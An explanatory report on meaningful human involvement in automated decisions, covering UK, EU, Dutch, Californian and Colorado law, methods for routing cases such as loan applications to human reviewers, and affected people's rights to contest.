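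The Uber case was easy in one respect, because the authority found no human involvement at all. Most employers and lenders can point to someone who was involved, even if that person only clicked a button.

### Green candidates and red candidates

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on recruitment, the regulator (the ICO) says a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the software's result without considering whether it is appropriate doesn't count.

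The ICO often found that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, which suggested that the recruitment software did more than support decisions. Most employers had told the ICO that the software only supported decisions, since managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves.

In the ICO's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can read everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red candidates received solely automated decisions.

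One hiring round can therefore contain both kinds of decision. If Brandt applies for a job and the tool labels her green, a manager weighs her application, but if it labels her red, the tool has in effect rejected her, even though the same manager pressed the button. An employer can't prove meaningful involvement in the rejections by describing how carefully it chose the people it interviewed.

The manager in the case study has an incentive to take the shortcut because it saves time. If 700 of 1,000 applicants are red, rejecting them at five seconds each takes about an hour, whereas reading each application for five minutes would take 58 hours. The ICO acknowledges that these tools exist to reduce human labour. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

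The ICO doesn't count managers and psychologists helping to design the scoring as human involvement in the decision, since they finished their work long before Brandt applied and can't influence what happens to her. It does accept a process in which a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides.

The ICO says employers may instead automate the decision openly, provided they apply the safeguards in Article 22C, which include a way to contest it. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers both options in more detail. It went out for consultation on 31 March 2026 and was still a draft in June.

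### The Dutch criteria

A manager can have the right to overrule the software but lack the time or information to do so. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the working conditions a reviewer needs more fully than the ICO's test does. It groups its criteria under four headings: the human, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. The authority stresses that the criteria are not a checklist and that not all of them fit every case.

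The reviewer should be able to consider all relevant facts, including ones that the software doesn't have. The authority gives the example of a warehouse employee whom an algorithm marks as underperforming because she clocked in later than her colleagues. A reviewer may quickly see that she had a dentist's appointment. The authority warns that if reviewers have no room for such judgements, the law may still treat the decision as solely automated. Reviewers also need to understand roughly how the algorithm works. If nobody knows both the subject and the software well enough, the authority suggests that a team do the review.

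The design of the screen also affects the review. A red risk score can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a figure such as 0.5 means little without an explanation of what it is based on. The authority would like reviewers to be able to check and correct the data.

The criteria for the process concern the reviewer's time and power to act. The authority sets no minimum number of minutes, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it considers a review less meaningful the less time the reviewer has. Daily targets can therefore weaken a review, as can fear of punishment or a lack of instructions. In another of the authority's examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the software has named the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to change the record.

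On governance, the authority recommends that organisations train reviewers and test whether the reviews work. One test is to count how often reviewers reject the software's result, though the authority treats this only as a starting point. If a credit officer agrees with 1,000 refusals in a row, the model may be very good or the officer may not be reading the files. To find out which, the bank can plant false results and see whether the officer notices.

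In Brandt's case, these criteria would probably rule out an officer who sees "0.87, refuse" and has 30 seconds per file. They would favour an officer who can open the court record, phone Brandt about her new employment contract and approve the loan without having to justify it to a hostile manager. The ICO would probably reach the same conclusions, because an officer without time or information can't really influence the decision, but the Dutch draft is more useful to anyone designing the officer's job.

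### What the AI Act adds

Under the GDPR, the main question is whether a person took part in a particular decision. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, even if the system only supports human decisions. So a bank can't avoid the Act's oversight duties by having an officer confirm every refusal.

Article 14 concerns how a high-risk system is designed, and its duties fall mainly on the provider. Overseers need the means to understand the system's limits, interpret and reverse its output, and stop it. They also need measures that help them notice malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias, and they must be free to decide not to use the system.

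The provider can build these measures into the software or tell the deployer what to put in place. How much is necessary depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For the bank's model, a sensible measure would be to display the date of birth on a court record next to the applicant's, though the Act doesn't prescribe anything that specific.

Under Article 26, the deployer must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
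- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support;
- ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system presents a risk;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
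- tell people if it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

Neither article generally requires a person to check each decision before it takes effect. A team that only monitors the overall pattern of refusals could therefore satisfy the AI Act, but Brandt's refusal would still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The bank therefore has to consider the two laws separately.

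The Act requires people to check individual results from remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less protection if both people make the same mistake, which they may well do when comparing the same two similar faces. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border forces are among the most likely users.

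Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk rules some Annex III systems that don't pose a significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it shouldn't help the company that sells a credit model to the bank or suitability scores to an employer.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed these oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including those for recruitment, credit and education. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm, the main reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

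Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market before the new date will come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Cooley adds that a provider may keep supplying further units of the same model as long as the design does not materially change. A bank could therefore still use an older scoring model in 2029 without the Act's safeguards. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

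### California's rule for dismissals

California's rule is narrower and applies only to employers who discipline or dismiss people. The bill, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, called it the No Robo Bosses Act, and his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described it as the first such law in the United States.

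Under the bill text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result, and must describe the employee's data on request. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

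The standard for the review itself is much weaker. The law sets no requirements for the reviewer's training or seniority, and the reviewer can corroborate the output with the same data that the system used. Personnel files and interviews also count as corroboration, but the reviewer doesn't have to consult them. The warehouse employee with the dentist's appointment would get little protection from this, because a reviewer could confirm from the time records that she clocked in late and approve the dismissal without asking her why. Online customer reviews can count too, so an employer might use the same poor ratings both to justify a dismissal and to corroborate it.

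The Legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. In June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), the ban on sole reliance still covered "deactivation", platforms' term for blocking a worker's account. The final version bans sole reliance only for discipline and termination, and its duties refer to employees, where earlier versions referred to workers. It probably wouldn't help a driver who works for a platform as an independent contractor. It also wouldn't help Brandt if software rejected her job application, because it doesn't cover hiring.

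SB 947 could be easier to enforce than its standard of review suggests, because once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is US$500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that unlawfully dismissed 40 people would face a US$20,000 penalty, although prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

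### Why a nominal human is tempting

An employer benefits from claiming that a person took part in its decisions. If the claim is accepted, the decisions fall outside the Article 22 prohibition in the EU, and the employer doesn't have to provide the Article 22C safeguards in the UK. Rejected applicants can rarely check the claim, because they see only a letter and not how long the manager spent on their application.

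Properly reviewing all 700 red candidates would take the employer 58 hours. If it openly automates the rejections and 20 candidates contest theirs, it might spend half an hour on each, or 10 hours in total. If a manager clicks through the list instead, that takes about one hour, and the employer can then claim that no candidate has a right to contest the decision. The quickest option gives applicants the least protection, unless a regulator looks closely.

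The law already forbids this tactic. The Dutch draft quotes European guidelines under which an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and the ICO treats rubber-stamped rejections as solely automated. The GDPR's accountability principle also requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. But many of the managers the ICO describes weren't fabricating anything. They probably believed they were making the decisions, and their employers believed it too. A regulator can find out whether they were by examining how the work is done, as the ICO did, but it can't do that for every employer.

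Under California's law, an employer that relies "primarily" on software must corroborate the result and notify the employee, so it may be tempted to say that the score was only one factor among several. Making the employer prove this reduces the temptation, but an employee who never receives a notice may not know to ask for proof.

Another way to weaken the incentive is to make it easier to automate openly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting GDPR Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal, which is separate from the AI Act changes that became law in July, was still pending in August 2026. PPC Land reports that it would let an organisation rely solely on software even where a person could have made the decision. That would settle the argument over whether automating Brandt's loan was "necessary" in the bank's favour.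 An employer that may automate openly has less reason to pay somebody to click to approve each decision, and its applicants would at least know that they can demand a review.

As the Uber case illustrates, the change could also leave a suspended driver without income until a later review. The right to that review helps only people who know about it and use it. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Employers would also still be tempted to claim meaningful human involvement, because doing so would let them avoid the safeguards. The proposal seems most defensible for decisions that an organisation can quickly reverse without lasting harm, and least defensible where the person loses an income at once.

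| Law | Decisions or systems covered | Human role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | In force; the Commission has proposed a rewrite |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Real part in each decision, or safeguards afterwards | In force; ICO guidance issued as a draft in March 2026 |
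| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, including decision support | Oversight of the system, with power to override and stop it | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
| AI Act Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification | Separate confirmation by two people, with exceptions | From 2 December 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroboration if the employer relies primarily on software | From 1 July 2027 |

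## How does a system decide which cases go to a person?

The laws on human oversight mostly let organisations choose which cases a person reads. A bank with 50,000 loan applications a month would need almost 4,200 staff hours to review each one for five minutes. If it has staff for only a tenth of that, it needs a way to select 5,000 files. Any refusal among the other 45,000 is a solely automated decision, so the GDPR's duties for such decisions apply.

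### Five triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule that ignores the model's score. The bank might have an officer read every application above €10,000, every application from someone in debt counselling, or every refusal. Such rules are easy to explain and audit, but they miss errors that their author didn't foresee. Under the first rule, an officer would read Ilse Brandt's file only because she wants a €12,000 car. If she wanted an €8,000 car, the false court judgment would go unnoticed. Reading every refusal would protect her either way, but it would take much more staff time and miss loans that the bank grants to people who can't repay them.

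The bank can instead have officers read files in which the model has low confidence, such as those with scores close to the threshold, where a small mistake in the file could change the result. This method misses errors in high-confidence decisions, such as a refusal in which a false entry has pushed the score far below the threshold.

A model can also give a confident score to an applicant unlike anyone in its training data, because it produces a number between 0 and 1 whatever the input. The EDPS reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases, some involving rare cancers that its training had not covered adequately. Software can measure how much a file differs from past files and send the outliers to an officer. This check misses errors in files that look ordinary, such as a stranger's debt recorded on the applicant's file.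 It may also single out people from small groups, such as recent immigrants, who then wait longer for an answer.

Disagreement between models is another possible trigger. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations, for example with and without worked examples in the prompt. The configurations disagreed about 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, and a disagreement trigger would have sent those to a person. On another 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label but human coders had chosen a different one. The trigger would not have sent these to a person, though the coders may have been wrong about some of them.

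Versions of one model are likely to share errors, and so are different models that read the same evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the probability that two checks both miss an error as

Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ | M₁)

where M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and second checks miss it. Suppose each check misses 10 per cent of errors. If they are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both. But if the second check misses 80 per cent of the errors that the first one missed, 8 per cent get through. Ten credit models that all read the false judgment in Brandt's file may agree that the bank should refuse her. A comparison with the date of birth in the court register would do more to expose the mistake than an eleventh model.

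Random sampling sends cases to a person whether or not anyone suspects an error. A 2 per cent sample misses about 98 per cent of individual errors, so it offers little protection to a particular applicant, but it can be used to estimate how many errors the other triggers miss. If officers read 900 of the bank's 45,000 remaining decisions and find 27 wrong, the bank can estimate that about 1,350 of the 45,000 are wrong.

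Without a sample, the bank may never find out. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that learn their own reliability from reviewers' answers. When such a system accepts the machine's answer, it doesn't learn whether that answer was right. If early results make one kind of case look safer than it is, the system stops sending those cases to reviewers and never gets the feedback that would correct the mistake. The paper's algorithm therefore starts with pessimistic estimates and sends more cases to people until it has enough feedback.

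### When is a review worth its cost?

A bank should send a case to a person when the machine's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of the review. This rule extends the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the reject option to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

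Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong about a case, h the probability that the reviewer is wrong about it, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. The machine's expected loss is pL. With a review, the expected loss is hL + c. The bank should therefore defer when

pL > hL + c, or p > h + c/L

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 10 and the reviewer errs in 5 per cent of such cases. The threshold is 0.05 + 10/100 = 0.15, so the bank should send a case to a reviewer when the machine's chance of error is above 15 per cent. If that chance is 20 per cent, leaving the case to the machine costs 20 on average, while a review costs 15 once the reviewer's errors are included. If it is 10 per cent, the machine's decision costs 10 on average, so the review isn't worth it.

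The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If an error costs 1,000, because someone might lose their home, the threshold falls to 6 per cent. If the reviewer errs in 20 per cent of cases, it rises to 30 per cent. The bank also needs the reviewer's error rate on the cases it would send, not on all files. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cases sent for review may be systematically harder.

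The rule depends even more on whose losses are counted. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank 90 and losing a good customer costs it 10, the nine-to-one ratio behind its threshold of 0.90. Refusing Brandt at 0.87 then has an expected loss of 8.7, less than the 10 that a review costs. The expected loss peaks at 9, for an applicant exactly at 0.90, so on these figures the bank would never pay for a review, even by an officer who made no mistakes. The calculation leaves out Brandt's own loss if she is wrongly refused. A bank that ignores that loss can follow the rule and review nobody, which is one reason for the law to give applicants a right to human intervention.

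### Calibration and confident errors

The bank doesn't know p, so it has to use the model's estimate. A model is calibrated if its estimates match what happens. For example, if it gives 1,000 decisions a 10 per cent chance of error, about 100 of them are wrong. An organisation can test this by grouping past decisions by their estimated chance of error and counting the actual errors in each group, although a lender can do so only for the loans it granted.

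If the model estimates the chance of error at 2 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, the case stays below the 15 per cent threshold for review and no officer sees it. The system therefore does not refer cases in which the model is confidently wrong, and lowering the threshold a little may not change that.

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, which asked, for example, whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Google's Gemini models gave a confidence of 100 per cent in up to 73 per cent of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and about a quarter of its answers were wrong even in the half of the cases where its stated confidence was highest.

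Poor calibration does less harm if the model still ranks its answers correctly by confidence. Suppose that answers marked 99 per cent are right 90 per cent of the time, and those marked 90 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time. The organisation can correct both figures and send the second group to reviewers. It can't do that if every answer has the same stated confidence. Chatrath and colleagues measured ranking by the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. This chance ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across the systems, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking had almost no correlation with accuracy, so buying the most accurate model doesn't guarantee useful referrals.

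How an organisation extracts a confidence score can matter as much as the model. Under one rule, which Yorke applied to all eight configurations of GPT-4o, any label with a score below 0.99 would go to a person. The configurations were almost equally accurate, at 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but the rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of their outputs. For every 10,000 outputs, staff would have between 90 and 4,100 to check, depending on the configuration.

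In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0 per cent of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent across all outputs. When the prompt told the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged 0.9 per cent and accuracy barely changed. The score came from one selected point in the output, which could fall before the final answer, so it may not have measured confidence in that answer. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. Nobody reviewed the flagged outputs. The experiment is still a good reason to retest a referral rule whenever the prompt changes.

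### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold treats all reviewers and all uncertain cases alike. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of two applicants, one self-employed and one with a foreign credit record. The credit officer judges 95 per cent of self-employed applicants correctly, but only 70 per cent of those with foreign credit records. The officer should get the self-employed applicant's file, but the model is more likely to be right about the other applicant.

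Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a system to make this distinction. One part of the system, h(x), predicts the answer for file x. Another, r(x), is 1 if the file goes to the reviewer and 0 if the prediction stands. With y as the correct answer and m as the reviewer's answer, training tries to minimise the average of

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y]

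where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The system therefore incurs a loss only for errors by whichever of the two decides the case. If reviews cost nothing, the best policy is to defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model.

This loss jumps between 0 and 1, which makes it hard to train on directly. Mou and colleagues explain a workable substitute that Mozannar and Sontag found in 2020. The model gets an extra output, "defer", alongside its possible answers. Training raises the output for the correct answer in every past file, and raises "defer" in the files that the reviewer got right. The trained system sends a case to a person when "defer" has the highest value.

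Several studies from 2026 extend the method to more realistic reviewers. One of them, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, tested a system that also learns which of several experts to consult. On images that people had labelled, the system was more accurate than a rule that deferred below 50 per cent confidence and picked an expert at random. Some of that advantage probably came from choosing better experts rather than from better decisions about which cases to defer.

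Other researchers take account of reviewers' tiredness. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Their system learns how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a session, and sends fewer cases when accuracy is likely to be low. On an image-sorting task with simulated reviewers, it improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed real people's answers, though one of the three was too small to distinguish from chance. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) goes further by treating each referral as extra workload that may make the reviewer less accurate later.

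These results don't yet show that the method would work in a credit office. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the effect of tiredness in their chest X-ray test to make the methods easier to compare, and didn't test the system with practising clinicians. They also warn that an employer could use the accuracy records to monitor staff, and that taking cases away from a tired reviewer reduces oversight just when the model may be wrong.

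The training data are a more basic obstacle. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that past cases include both the correct answer and the expert's answer, and that conditions stay the same after training. A lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it uses its officers' past decisions as the correct answers, the officers will always appear to be right, even when they were prejudiced. The paper also warns that an improvement in average accuracy can hide differences in error rates between groups of people.

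### How many cases need review?

An organisation can also start from the reliability it wants and work out how many reviews that takes. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the reliability of the machine and reviewers together as

R = c × a + (1 − c) × aₕ

where c is now the share of cases that the machine decides alone, a is its accuracy on those cases, and aₕ is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. They set a target of 76 per cent and chose a confidence threshold for each system on half of the 750 audits. They then tested it on the other half, requiring the lower end of the statistical margin of error to reach the target.

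| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to review | Estimated reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more reviews to meet the target because its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Sonnet 5 was right in about 84 per cent of the cases it kept, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the target only by sending every case to a person.

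But the shares at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 but needed far more reviews, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

Wang and colleagues argue from their comparison of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 that the burden of oversight can be measured, but they assumed that human reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time and did not measure their accuracy. On that assumption, no system can exceed 90 per cent reliability, and every system needs people to review more than 90 per cent of cases to reach a target of 85 per cent. If reviewers were right only 75 per cent of the time, Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76 per cent target, but GPT-5.4 would miss even that.

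A referral can also show the reviewer where to look. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated extra checks on applications for SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. He compared a statistical risk score, which shows staff which household to check, with AI flags, which would identify a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip.

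Of the 27 jurisdictions with error rates of 6 per cent or more, the risk score alone brought 25 below 6 per cent, AI flags alone brought 19, and the two together brought 26. Where both the risk score alone and the combination succeeded, the risk score alone typically took about seven times as much review time as the combination.

That difference depends heavily on what Chohlas-Wood assumed about the AI:

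- It flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in the documents, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct.
- It can't detect income that an applicant never reported.
- Checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time.
- Without a flag, checking one part of a file, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50 per cent of the time.

Staff can check 12 flags in an hour, which leads to about 7.7 corrections (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the same hour, they can check six parts of files without flags and correct at most three, even if all six contain errors. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time, and the combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions, but nobody has yet shown that an AI system can find SNAP errors this reliably. The simulation also leaves out the cost of developing the AI and doesn't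 measure whether the checks would delay benefits or prevent wrongful refusals.

### When the queue is full

A good trigger can still select more cases than staff can read. If officers can review 200 files a day and the triggers select 250, the backlog grows by 50 a day. After 40 working days, 2,000 applicants are waiting, and a new applicant will wait ten working days. The bank can hire more officers, send them fewer files or give them less time for each. Cutting the time is the easiest to hide, because officers complete more reviews even though each one is less meaningful.

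Saketos and colleagues add waiting to the cost rule. Their system defers a case only if the expected cost of the machine's error exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of making the queue longer. If one officer in the earlier example clears one case a day and each day of waiting costs 1, a case that joins an empty queue adds 1, which raises the threshold from 15 to 16 per cent. A case that joins behind 20 others adds 21, which raises the threshold to 36 per cent. Allowing for delays to later cases would usually raise it further.

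In simulations with medical exam questions, adjusting the threshold for review to the length of the queue outperformed ignoring the queue once the experts could no longer keep up. This is efficient, but hard to defend to two people with identical files. An applicant with a 30 per cent chance of a wrong decision gets a review in a quiet week but not in a busy one. A bank could avoid this by fixing the threshold in advance and hiring enough officers to review every case that meets it.

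When the queue in this model is full, the machine's answer stands because nobody has time to check it. That may be acceptable for an exam question, but if the answer is to stop someone's benefit, the payments end without review.

A safer default is the outcome that does the least harm if it is wrong. Suppose software flags 100 households that each receive €800 a month, 30 of them are ineligible, and reviews take two months. Continuing to pay all 100 costs the agency €48,000 in incorrect payments, some of which it may recover. Stopping all the payments withholds €112,000 from the 70 eligible households, who may fall behind on their rent before anyone reviews their cases.

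The right default during a review depends on the decision. A platform could let a driver with low ratings keep working, but might have to suspend one accused of assaulting a passenger. A bank can't easily recover a €12,000 loan, so it could reasonably withhold the money while Brandt waits, but it should tell her that her application is under review, not refused. Continuing benefit payments is also risky for the recipient, because the agency may later demand the money back, as the Dutch tax authority did from parents. The agency should say at the start whether it will reclaim the payments.

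Each default also needs a time limit, after which the case goes to a manager who can assign more staff. Otherwise an agency that benefits from the default has little reason to clear the queue, and a temporary suspension can last for months without anyone having decided to impose it.

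## How can an affected person get a decision reviewed?

If none of the bank's triggers sends Ilse Brandt's file to a credit officer, she has to ask for a review herself. The bank must first tell her she can, then give her argument to someone with the power to approve the loan.

### From refusal to answer

The refusal letter should tell Brandt that software made the decision, that a person can review it, and where to write. If it doesn't, she may assume that a credit officer has already read her file and that asking again is pointless.

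She also needs reasons specific enough to dispute. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's new rules, gives the example of a job applicant who is told only that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer had said that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant could check the record or question how the employer applied the requirement. Without such reasons, Brandt would probably write to the bank about her salary rather than the debt.

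Brandt knows that the bank relied on a court judgment, and she now needs to see the entry and find out where it came from. The first draft of Colorado's rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), required deployers to name each source, including courts and data brokers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that deployers with many suppliers may be unable to trace every source, and proposes naming categories such as "public records" instead. The objection is fair for data that has passed through several brokers. But if the bank told Brandt only "public records", she would have to guess which court to ask about the debtor's date of birth, even though the bank has the court's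 name in its file.

The person then needs a way to submit evidence. The original application form had no field for Brandt's employment contract, and a complaint form that offers only a list of standard grounds would have the same fault. Under the Colorado draft, the person's own statement that data is wrong is enough if the deployer got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it. Without this rule, Brandt could have to disprove the data, as Robodebt recipients had to disprove the department's guess.

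The bank could delete the debt from its data and still leave the refusal in place, so the draft gave people a right to have the decision made again with the corrected data.

The reviewer should be someone other than the original decision maker, who may want to defend the first result. Nobody at the bank personally refused Brandt, but the manager who bought the model or set the threshold has a similar interest. The Colorado draft required an independent reviewer "whenever feasible", protected from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. It also banned the use of automated decision-making technology to assist the review. The ban would stop a reviewer from using a second model to get the answer, but it is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, under which some reviews would consist of repairing the software and running the case again.

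Without a deadline, the bank could answer after someone else has bought the car. A quick answer usually helps a rejected applicant more than suspending the decision during the review. Suspension can let a tenant stay at home after a landlord refuses to renew the lease, but suspending the bank's refusal doesn't give Brandt €12,000.

The response to a review request should include reasons. If Brandt is told only "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands", she can't tell whether anyone opened her attachments. The Colorado draft required the reviewer to explain what kind of review took place and give reasons specific to the evidence, without reciting the system's general logic.

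If the bank still refuses, an outside body must be able to review the case. Otherwise, the bank has the final say on its own mistake. A data protection authority can order the bank to correct Brandt's record and comply with her rights, though it wouldn't normally order the bank to lend to her.

### What the European and British rules provide

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives an affected person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It does not mention an independent reviewer or pausing the decision during the review.

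Other articles fill some of these gaps. Under Article 12, the organisation must respond within a month, but can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses to act, it must explain why and tell the person that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. She can also claim compensation for damage.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR doesn't apply when EU or national law authorises the automated decision. A person who loses a benefit through such a decision may therefore depend on national appeal procedures, whereas Brandt could rely on the GDPR.

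*Automated decision-making*, a section of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that are solely automated, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The duty to inform is the clearest addition to the EU's list of safeguards.

The ICO's draft guidance on these duties, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), interprets that information to mean an explanation of the particular decision. Repeating the general description from a privacy notice isn't enough. For a loan, the person might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The ICO also says that spot checks don't count as human intervention, because the people affected by the decision didn't request them. The deadlines are the same as under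 the GDPR. Brandt could exercise all her rights in a single letter.

Police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the four safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. If they do, a human must meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect could get this review without knowing about it, and without being able to tell the reviewer about anything missing from the file. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, defining what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the scope of these rights could change without a new Act.

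The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge an online platform's decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform can't decide them solely by automated means. It must give reasons for the outcome.

Article 21 then lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It can charge the user no more than a nominal fee, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body's decisions don't bind the platform, but the user can still go to court. Most small platforms are exempt from both articles.

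The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, protects people who find work through apps. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. For a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

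### Colorado's law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets a person request "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision that software "materially influenced", and ask how to correct factual errors in her data. The deployer of the software must write to her within 30 days of the decision to describe it and the software's role in it, and to explain her rights. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 on education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services.

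The statute sets stronger requirements for that review than the GDPR, which mentions human intervention without defining it. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output.

Colorado's law also covers decision support, so an employer doesn't avoid the review duty by having a recruiter confirm each rejection. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. They presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer saw it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they could disagree.

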